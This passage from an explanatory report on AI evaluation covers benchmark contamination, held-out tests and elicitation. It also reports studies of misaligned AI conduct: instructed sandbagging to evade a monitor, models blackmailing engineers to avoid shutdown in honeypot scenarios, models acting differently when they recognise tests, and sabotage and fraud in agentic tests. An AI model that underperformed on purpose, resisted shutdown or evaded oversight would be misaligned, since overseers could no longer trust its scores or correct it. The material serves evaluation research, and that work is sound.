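It also misses some direct contamination. If each word counts as one token, a 100-word passage contains 81 sequences of 20 words. Changing one word near the middle alters 20 of them, so three well-spaced changes alter 60 and leave 21, or 26%. An almost verbatim copy would therefore pass a 40% filter. Angulo and colleagues cite work by Shuo Yang and others, who trained a fairly small model on rephrased test items of the kind that such filters miss and raised its score to the level of GPT-4.

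After filtering, Anthropic staff searched the training data by hand and confirmed low contamination for many evaluations, but Anthropic also found that rephrased AIME questions had got through with their solutions. One sign of contamination was the model's response to a problem that asked for the sum of two numbers. Its faulty working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it then wrote the correct answer, 237.

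*IronLLM*, a 2026 report on compact models, describes a different approach. Its developers searched the pretraining text for 5-grams, giving more weight to rarer phrases. For the instruction data used in later training, they also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, which can reveal paraphrases. They counted a sample as contaminated only if both its meaning and the answer it asked for matched a test item. They did not count similar items written independently, so their definition deliberately leaves out distributional contamination. They could also have missed paraphrases in the pretraining text, because the embedding search covered only the instruction data.

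Some matches between test and training data are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that CivilComments, a test built from news sites, overlaps with training data because both quote the same articles. A match on a stock phrase from law school admission tests may show only that the training data contain similar questions. Developers also use different sequence lengths and thresholds. Some allow gaps, and OpenAI compared characters instead of tokens for GPT-4. Overlap figures are therefore hard to compare unless the developers used the same rule.

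### Canary strings and cut-off dates

The BIG-bench project introduced canary strings in 2022. Each is a long, arbitrary sequence of characters that is very unlikely to occur by chance. Developers can delete any document that contains one from their training data. If a trained model can recite the string, its training data probably included a document containing it.

The method works only if people copy the string along with the test, and Zhang and colleagues note that they often don't. The test's source documents never contained the string. A model may also have learned it from a page that merely discusses it, so reciting it is only weak evidence that the model saw the questions.

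Developers disagree about how useful canaries are. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce them. Google chooses to look for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the strings. The post argues that this method is weaker, but a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger because it finds a question whether or not anyone attached a string. A canary can still flag a page that discusses a test without quoting it, and the same commenter would use both methods. The Claude result is more puzzling because Anthropic said that it did filter on canaries, and its public statements don't explain how the string got through.

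If a test was created after the cut-off date for the training data, the model cannot have trained on it, so the search is unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of 21–22 March 2026. The contest took place after Anthropic had collected "almost all" of the training data, and the company says it is confident that there was no contamination. It also used 71 problems that the maintainers of the ArXivMath benchmark had drawn from papers in March and April.

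This is good evidence against direct and temporal contamination, though "almost all" leaves a small remainder that readers cannot inspect. Outsiders have to trust the developer about the date, and later rounds of training can add newer material. A new problem may still depend on an older result or follow a familiar template. The protection also weakens over time, as it does for benchmarks built from recent videos.

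People also use dates to infer contamination. If a model does well on old problems and badly on new ones, they conclude that it memorised the old ones, as they did with GPT-4 and Codeforces. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that merely reformatting the questions can create or remove this pattern, so they treat date splits as evidence rather than proof.

### Testing without the training data

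Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model. Zhang and colleagues describe several of these "black-box" methods. Golchin and Surdeanu give the model a benchmark's name and the beginning of an item, then check whether it completes the item. Shi and others look at the words in a passage that the model rates least probable, expecting their probabilities to be higher if the model was trained on the passage.

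Oren and others use the order of a benchmark's items to test whether a model has seen the file. Most benchmarks would work equally well in any order, so a model that has never seen the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A tester could compare the published order with 99 random shuffles. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would be the most probable of the 100 only about once in 100 tries, so if it ranks first, the model has probably seen the file. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, though, and it could easily miss questions that appeared one at a time on separate pages in the training data.

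These methods rely on assumptions about how models memorise, often including that the text appeared many times. A developer could train a model not to reveal what it has seen. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, a 2026 study of Arabic corpora, reports that traces of memorisation can be faint in modern models and that small changes of wording can change the result.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three newer methods on 25 models whose exposure they could establish, and then on commercial models. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 checks (60%).

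One experiment shows why. It used Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half the samples came from data on which the models had trained and half from data held out from training. Each method made 32 judgements:

| Method | How it works | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the model's reaction to the suspect set with its reaction to a similar set it has not seen | 28 |
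| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Does the same, but has another model write the comparison set | 12 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether showing the model one item from the set makes it less confident about another | 16 |

CoDeC flagged every sample, including those the models had never seen, so it got half right. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to generate a realistic comparison set. LLM Dataset Inference did well, but an auditor using it needs a comparison set that is certain to be unseen and is of the same kind as the suspect set. If the two sets differ in kind, as a benchmark's training and test portions may, the method can wrongly report that difference as exposure.

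Angulo and colleagues call detection "a floor" because it can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. Acquired contamination is the easiest type to check for, because evaluators already have the transcripts and need no help from the developer.

### Estimating how much a model remembered

When filtering has failed, a developer can still try to estimate how much contamination affected the scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used another Claude model to compare each SWE-bench solution with the reference solution and estimate the probability that it had been memorised. The auditing model looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem on which a solution from any of the compared models was flagged,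 and scored the models again.

It repeated this at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The smallest original lead was 9.5 points, on the multilingual version, so the kind of memorisation the auditor could detect does not explain the improvement.

The absolute scores are less reliable. A model that remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote different code might go undetected. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In the same card, Anthropic describes SWE-bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage" but reports signs of memorisation in it. Either those signs were false alarms or "leakage" means something narrower than the answer being in the training data.

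For CharXiv, Anthropic confirmed that most of the question-answer pairs were in its training text. Its "held-out variants" for this benchmark were 100 rewritten questions that asked, for example, for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. Heavy reliance on memorised answers should have produced a drop. A modest effect could still go undetected in a sample of 100, especially if the new questions were slightly easier, as the three higher scores might suggest.

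To check for memorised answers, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview without web access on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model scored 86.9% with its tools and 24.0% with no tools and no separate reasoning step. Some of the correct answers without tools came at the end of long transcripts in which the model worked through the possibilities from what it knew. Counting only short transcripts gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorised answers. The bound is rough, because a model may need some working to recall a memorised answer, but readers learn more from it than from an assurance that the test is "uncontaminated".

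## How a loose term changes a safety conclusion

A vague or false term can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. Training on the test questions usually raises a model's score, which makes the model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous abilities but safer on a test of refusals, honesty or resistance to attack. Weak elicitation lowers a capability score, so the model may appear unable to do something it could do with better prompts or tools. Similarly, a weak attacker in a safeguard test gets through less often than a determined one would.

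| Fault in the test | Dangerous-capability test | Safeguard or alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the test material | Score too high, so the model looks more dangerous | Score too high, so the model looks safer |
| Weak elicitation or weak attacks | Score too low, so the model looks less dangerous | Score too high, so the model looks safer |

Three of the four errors involve a score that is too high, but only one of them gives a false alarm. Developers also have more reason to look for that error, since it can delay a release.

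The terms come from research meant to show that a model is good at something. A high zero-shot score is impressive there because the task is harder without examples in the prompt. But when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, zero-shot testing is a weakness, because the testers didn't find out whether examples would have helped.

### Two cases with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on 200 questions about dangerous laboratory work. One model can correctly answer 45% of such questions it hasn't seen before, but its training data included 40 of the 200 with their answers. It gets those 40 right, plus 72 of the other 160, and scores 56%. The developer adds unnecessary safeguards, and the model refuses to help some legitimate researchers.

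A second model has seen none of the questions. It scores 42% when tested zero-shot and without tools, but it could score 60% if the testers gave it worked examples and let it check its work with software. The developer can truthfully report "42%, zero-shot, on a held-out set" and release the model without the extra safeguards.

If the second model had also trained on 40 of the questions, it would have scored about 54%. The leak would have offset the weak elicitation and put the score on the correct side of the threshold. A developer who found the leak and dropped those questions would get 42% again and wrongly clear the model. Removing contamination is still worth doing, but it can make an inability claim less safe unless the developer also improves the elicitation.

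A high score on leaked questions can still reflect a real risk. A model that has memorised how to rescue a failed virus culture can tell a user how to do it. The leak can mislead the developer only about how well the model handles problems it hasn't seen.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 98% of attacks of the kind it was trained on and 80% of attacks of a new kind. Out of 1,000 attempts of each kind, 20 familiar attacks and 200 new ones get through. The developer could test the safeguard on 1,000 freshly written prompts of the familiar kind, call them "held-out" because none of them was in the training data, and report 98%. The sampling error would be about one percentage point either way. A larger sample would reduce that error, but the test still wouldn't measure how well the safeguard blocks new attacks.

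Adding a few new attacks to the test doesn't solve the problem if the developer reports only an average. If a safeguard blocks 98% of familiar attacks and 80% of new ones, a test with 900 familiar attacks and 100 new ones gives an average of 96.2%. But attackers look for whatever works, and they can try again. If attempts succeed independently, someone who makes ten attempts of the new kind has an 89% chance of getting through at least once, compared with 18% for the familiar kind. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report results for that number.

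### What "cannot" assumes

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an inability argument as an argument that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. A direct argument relies on tests of the action itself, and an indirect one relies on tests of a skill that the action is supposed to require. Both depend on the model having performed as well as it could in the test.

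That assumption can fail when a model refuses to answer. OpenAI's April 2025 *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports results on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The versions OpenAI intended to launch refused all the operational planning steps. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests, which scored above 20% in every category. If OpenAI had published only the launch versions' results, readers could have mistaken refusal for inability and overlooked the risk from users who get around refusals.

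The scoring rule can matter just as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records three rules used for different risks. Hacking challenges used "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while tests of AI self-improvement often used a single attempt. Multiple-choice biology questions used "consensus@32", which takes the most common of 32 answers. Extra attempts raise a score under pass@12, as in the example of the 92% score, but can lower it under consensus@32. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, its expected score is 72% under pass@12 and close to zero under consensus@32. A reader who knows only that the questions were held-out can't tell which of these figures a report gives.

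A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a test in which Anthropic told the model to imitate a weaker one on coding tasks without alerting a monitor. When the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, the model cut its performance by more than a third without raising much more suspicion. When the monitor could see its reasoning, the model was no better at this than earlier models. The model was following instructions, so the test shows that a low score could be deliberate, but it isn't evidence that any published score was. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

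A low score, even a well-elicited one, supports the claim that a model cannot cause a harm only if the harm requires the tested skill. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. It then used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two.

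*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls had let a single bad change through. Because these were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model would escape notice for long, but they do show that it might not have to in order to cause severe harm. A more precise stealth score would not fix this problem in the safety case.

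*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. On that view, a low score usually supports at most the claim that "we did not find this ability with these methods".

### o3 and the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI's o3 received an accurate score that hid a change in ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI tested o3 on 350 of SecureBio's questions, which it called "fully held-out", in a single-answer format, where the model picks one option. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59%.

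A reader would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting, and perhaps that safeguards adequate for o1 would also be adequate for o3. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, so that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. The harder format also magnifies small differences between models. If each question has five statements and a model judges each statement independently, a model that is right about 81% of statements gets all five right 35% of the time, and one that is right about 85% gets all five right 44% of the time. A gap of four points per statement becomes nine points per question. Which gap matters more depends on whether a user could recover from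 one wrong piece of advice.

Chance may explain part of the discrepancy. With 350 questions, a score of 59% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the true difference behind two equal scores could be several points. The nine-point gap is harder to explain by chance, because it is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference if the later test was of similar size and the errors were independent. But the two tests differed in their questions as well as their format, because OpenAI had used an early version with a slightly different set.

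The single-answer result still showed that o3 was good at virology. OpenAI reported that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human baseline of 40%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in the harder format expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 outperformed 94% of them. In both formats o3 did better than the experts, but only one format showed an improvement over o1.

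"Fully held-out" could have been true in both formats, so a better definition would not have helped. Readers needed to know how the choice of format affected the score. OpenAI stated the format but did not explain its effect, although it did so for another biology test in the same card. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the card.

o3's 59% can still mislead people who compare models over time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer model, scored 52% in the recommended format. Someone who knew only the name of the test would conclude that Beam was worse at virology than o3, but o3's comparable score is 44%. Some developers change other conditions too. A Future of Life Institute comparison lists xAI as running only the text questions, while others included images. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*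 avoids some of this confusion because it states that the model scored about 54% without the Codex harness, the software that runs it as an agent.

### Held-out tests of alignment training

A test of a model's behaviour needs stricter separation from training than a test of its capability. A model that learns chemistry from one set of questions and passes a new set of the same kind has learned some chemistry. But if a model is trained not to blackmail people in one kind of story and passes new stories of that kind, it may have learned only how to handle those stories, while the safety claim is about situations that nobody wrote a story for.

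In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

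Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios like those in three honeypot tests, and its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. They then produced new responses in which the model reasoned more openly about its values. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, in which another model tests the target in a much wider range of situations. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

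They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on it produced the same improvement on the honeypots with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. Two models could therefore have nearly identical honeypot scores and behave differently elsewhere, so a reader would need to know what each was trained on to interpret the scores.

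Anthropic used the honeypot-like scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, it reports running about 52,000 prompts from its honeypot suite and finding two deceptive actions. This result would mean that the true rate of deceptive actions is very probably below 1 in 7,000 only if the prompts were independent samples of the situations the model will meet, and they weren't. Anthropic says in the Haiku 4.5 card that the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so for judging how the model behaves in new situations, the effective sample is much closer to three than to 52,000.

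The passage with the 52,000 prompts warns that the model often considered whether it was being tested, but does not mention training on similar scenarios. A later passage, on the model's internal workings, says that another set of honeypots came from "a distribution very similar to ones we used in training". A reader who saw only the first passage would have trusted the result too much.

Sonnet 4.5 did improve more broadly. It scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's automated audit, though other parts of its training may explain this. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypot-like scenarios.

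For an alignment test, "held-out" should mean that the developer did not train on the test scenarios or others built to the same pattern, and did not use the results to choose among training methods. Kutasov and colleagues describe their honeypot tests as held out and unlike the rest of the training data, which is a good standard for the advice dataset. But they also used those tests to compare datasets, so the tests were held out from training and not from development. Their audit is therefore better evidence, provided they did not also use it to compare datasets.

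What counts as "the same pattern" is a matter of judgement, as it was for "unseen" image classes. Authors can help readers judge by describing the closest material in the training data. For the advice dataset, they could write that the model was trained on conversations about users' dilemmas but tested on a dilemma that it faced itself and could act on.

A test can meet the definition of "held-out" and still give misleading results because the model recognises it as a test. Anthropic withheld the full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 for this reason, saying it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations. For Sonnet 4.5, it filtered obviously unrealistic elements out of its audits, which reduced the model's awareness of being tested by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. Recognition therefore made the model look safer, though the measured effect was small.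 Authors should report separately whether the model recognised the test, since the term "held-out" doesn't cover this.

New scenarios also continue to reveal problems. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Does one score ever decide?

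Developers don't base safety decisions on one score, so a single mislabelled result may rarely change the outcome. OpenAI used four biology tests when it decided that o3 was below its High level. On the one that asked models to fix laboratory protocols, every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High, the Future of Life Institute lists five sets of internal tests and external tests by SecureBio.

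Some safety cases also rely on more than tests of ability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's scheming argument and lists its weak points. According to the paper, many of them would be fatal to an inability argument alone but are less serious in the new version, which relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. For example, a model that hides its abilities during tests undermines the inability argument but not the arguments about control.

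No documented release decision appears to have depended on one mislabelled score. The o3 virology result comes closest, but it probably made little difference, because OpenAI already described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A more accurate comparison with o1 would have strengthened that warning, but nothing in the card suggests it would have moved o3 to High.

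The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists, because developers rarely publish enough to tell. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three model reports they examined stated specifically which results would have changed its conclusions. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the document had influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

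Having several tests helps less if they share a fault. Suppose each of four tests has a 20% chance of giving false reassurance. If the errors are independent, all four will mislead together about once in 600 cases. If the errors all come from the same weak elicitation, this could happen in as many as one case in five. The reworked DeepMind argument has this problem because its claims about stealth and situational awareness both rest on the same method of proxy testing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, finds a similar pattern in Anthropic's alignment assessment, where doubts about the behavioural measures, test awareness and the use of similar models as judges all bear on one reassuring verdict. The author claims only that the reassurance goes beyond the evidence in places, not that the model is unsafe.

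If poor elicitation leads a developer to conclude wrongly that one model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer may also rely on that conclusion for several later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card sets alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may be nearing a critical level of some dangerous capability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will not reach the critical level either. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) focuses on Claude Opus 4 but is structured so that Anthropic can apply the analysis to later models with similar capabilities and risks.

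## Experiments on how much exposure to test material changes scores

Suppose a model saw a share *c* of a test's items during training. It gets a fraction *m* of those items right and a fraction *a* of the rest. Its reported score is

S = (1 − c)a + cm

and exposure has inflated that score by

S − a = c(m − a).

If the model saw 30% of the items and answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest, it scores 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%, nine points above its accuracy on unseen items. If it saw only 5% of the items, with the same accuracies, its score would be 1.5 points too high.

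Readers see only the score, *S*. A score of 69% could come from a model that saw none of the test items and has a true accuracy of 69%, or from one that saw half of them, gets 90% of those right, and has a true accuracy of 48%. Outsiders usually can't find out *c*, the share of items the model saw, and a developer's own count depends on the rule it uses to match test items to training data.

A developer can't find *m* just by scoring the matched items separately, because those items may have been easier to begin with. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a near-copy in the training data. To measure the effect of exposure, the developer would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that hadn't seen the items, and normally no such model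 exists.

Talwar's *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves more generally that an evaluator can't estimate a model's true accuracy solely from its answers to test items the developer may have trained on. The exception is when nearly all real questions come from a small set.

Researchers have found three ways around the problem. They can train a model on test items deliberately, which fixes *c* and lets them measure *m* − *a*. They can write a new test to match an old public one, which gives them *a*, and therefore the total inflation, even if they don't know *c* or *m*. They can also alter the old items, hoping that memorised answers will no longer help.

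### Training on rephrased test items

The best-known deliberate exposure experiment is from Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword test items until a word-matching filter no longer recognised them, then trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the results. These are the scores for the models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

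| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 28.7 | 95.3 |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. Much of the benefit remained when the test material was translated. Training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and answer options gave a score of 80.9 on MMLU, and training on HumanEval solutions rewritten in C gave 48.2 on HumanEval.

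The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary leaks matter, because the models trained on every test item (*c* = 1) 16 times and were tested with no further training. The same researchers found near-copies of 8–18% of HumanEval in samples of widely used training data. If the measured effect of 45.1 points shrank in proportion to the share of items leaked, those copies would inflate scores by 3.6 to 8.1 points. That is probably still too high for a model that saw each item only once or twice.

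### When exposure also helps with unseen items

The formula assumes that seeing some items doesn't help a model with the others. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They studied "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model everything it needs to solve that item. For example, one test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written function that does the same thing.

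The researchers split each of three benchmarks in half: MuSR (reasoning problems set in stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP (simple Python tasks). They trained the model on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training material | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
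|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, most altered duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, most altered duplicates | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

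The MuSR result is awkward for anyone who checks for contamination by comparing seen and unseen items. After training on exact copies, the two halves differ by only 0.6 points, so the check would suggest that exposure hardly mattered, yet the overall score has risen by more than 21. If *a′* is the accuracy on unseen items after exposure, the full inflation is

c(m − a) + (1 − c)(a′ − a)

and the usual check misses the part that raised both halves equally.

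Whether that part counts as inflation depends on the claim: the score may be accurate for MuSR problems and too high only as a measure of reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect "shallow generalization", meaning that scores improve on the rest of the benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Training on text that was only similar in topic barely changed the MuSR score, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain the gains.

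The evidence that the gains don't extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. The control for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model that can hardly do the control task might not improve on it even if its reasoning had improved. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which aren't much like logic puzzles. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, which the model could do reasonably well. Training on duplicates raised its HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on unseen MBPP items, which suggests that the model got better at Python.

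ZebraLogic has another problem. At least 49.5% of its test set was already in Olmo 3's training data word for word, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't unseen. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

### A realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues also checked how common semantic duplicates are in ordinary training data. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 GB in total, and found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of Codeforces problems. Standard filters removed very few of them. The MBPP result isn't surprising, because its problems include routine programming tasks, such as flattening a list, that a training set would normally include.

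About 40% of the 0.1% of training examples closest to each MBPP item were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers then took 10,000 ordinary examples, replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates (four for each of 125 test items), and trained three models on the result. They compared these with models trained on the original 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored higher on the other 125 test items, whose duplicates were not included, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

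The two Qwen results are fairly convincing, since the gap was already significant after five passes. Olmo 3 showed no difference at that stage, and part of its later gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

"Realistic" overstates the case, though, because the rate comes from MBPP and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The model was also trained on each problem 40 times, in ten passes over four duplicates, with no other training afterwards.

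### How much models forget

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues mainly ask whether later training erases the effect of exposure to test questions. They trained models from scratch on data with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks inserted at random points, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 others they had kept out.

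Exposure had a large effect when little further training followed. The Chinchilla rule, a 2022 guideline for using computing power efficiently, recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained at that ratio scored 52% on questions it had never seen, 68% on those seen 4 times and 95% on those seen 144 times. For a model half that size, four exposures added about 15 percentage points. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single exposure could add up to 3 points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003% of the training data.

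The effect shrank with longer training. For the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, 12 exposures to the test questions added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the questions were inserted early and training continued on clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave no advantage.

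They repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Inserting four benchmarks four times each raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining run, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Scores on two benchmarks returned to their clean levels, while the other two stayed about 2 points too high.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a routine training step that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, each update multiplies the contribution of earlier ones by (1 − γλ). With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that contribution halves in about 23,000 updates. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues use weight decay as a conservative guide to forgetting in models that were too expensive for them to train. On that basis, OLMo-7B has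 probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of training, and Llama 3 405B what it saw in the first 10%.

This is good evidence that one stray copy of a benchmark, early in a long training run, usually does little harm. Such long runs are common, since many recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. But the calculation for Llama 3 doesn't support this conclusion for the other 90% of its data, and a model has little time to forget test items that enter during the last stages of training. Forgetting also depended on new text. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off before the advantage had gone. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset in this way, which may be why Spiesberger and colleagues found lasting effects.

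The experiments with small models also couldn't have detected much shallow generalization, because they measure memory of particular questions. They compare scores on seen and unseen questions, and the researchers removed near-duplicates so that exposure to one question wouldn't affect scores on another.

Multiple-choice tests may also be unusually easy to contaminate, since the model only has to pick the right option. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions, by pretraining dozens of models on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of the test set. Scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but the largest had just 344 million parameters, so it is hard to say how many copies would sharply raise a current model's score.

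Exposure also doesn't matter for some tests. Talwar's example is a chatbot for a transit agency. Passengers will constantly ask what a monthly pass costs, and the chatbot needs to get this right whether or not it has seen the question. Removing the question from the test because it appears online would make the test worse. Talwar proves that when a small number of questions accounts for most real use, an evaluator can get an accurate score from items the model may have trained on. This result would seldom help with a safety claim about rare or novel requests.

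### New tests built to match old ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of exposure in models already in use, rather than exposing models deliberately. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. The writers aimed for the same number of solution steps, and the team discarded some problems so that the answers would be similar in size.

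The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. (An earlier version of the paper reported a maximum drop of 13%.) With sets of this size and accuracy around 70%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller gaps but not a gap of 8. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it.

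Leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no gap. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or that the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. On that explanation, *a* in the formula had risen close to *m*, leaving little for exposure to add. Even models with large gaps could do the task, as Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

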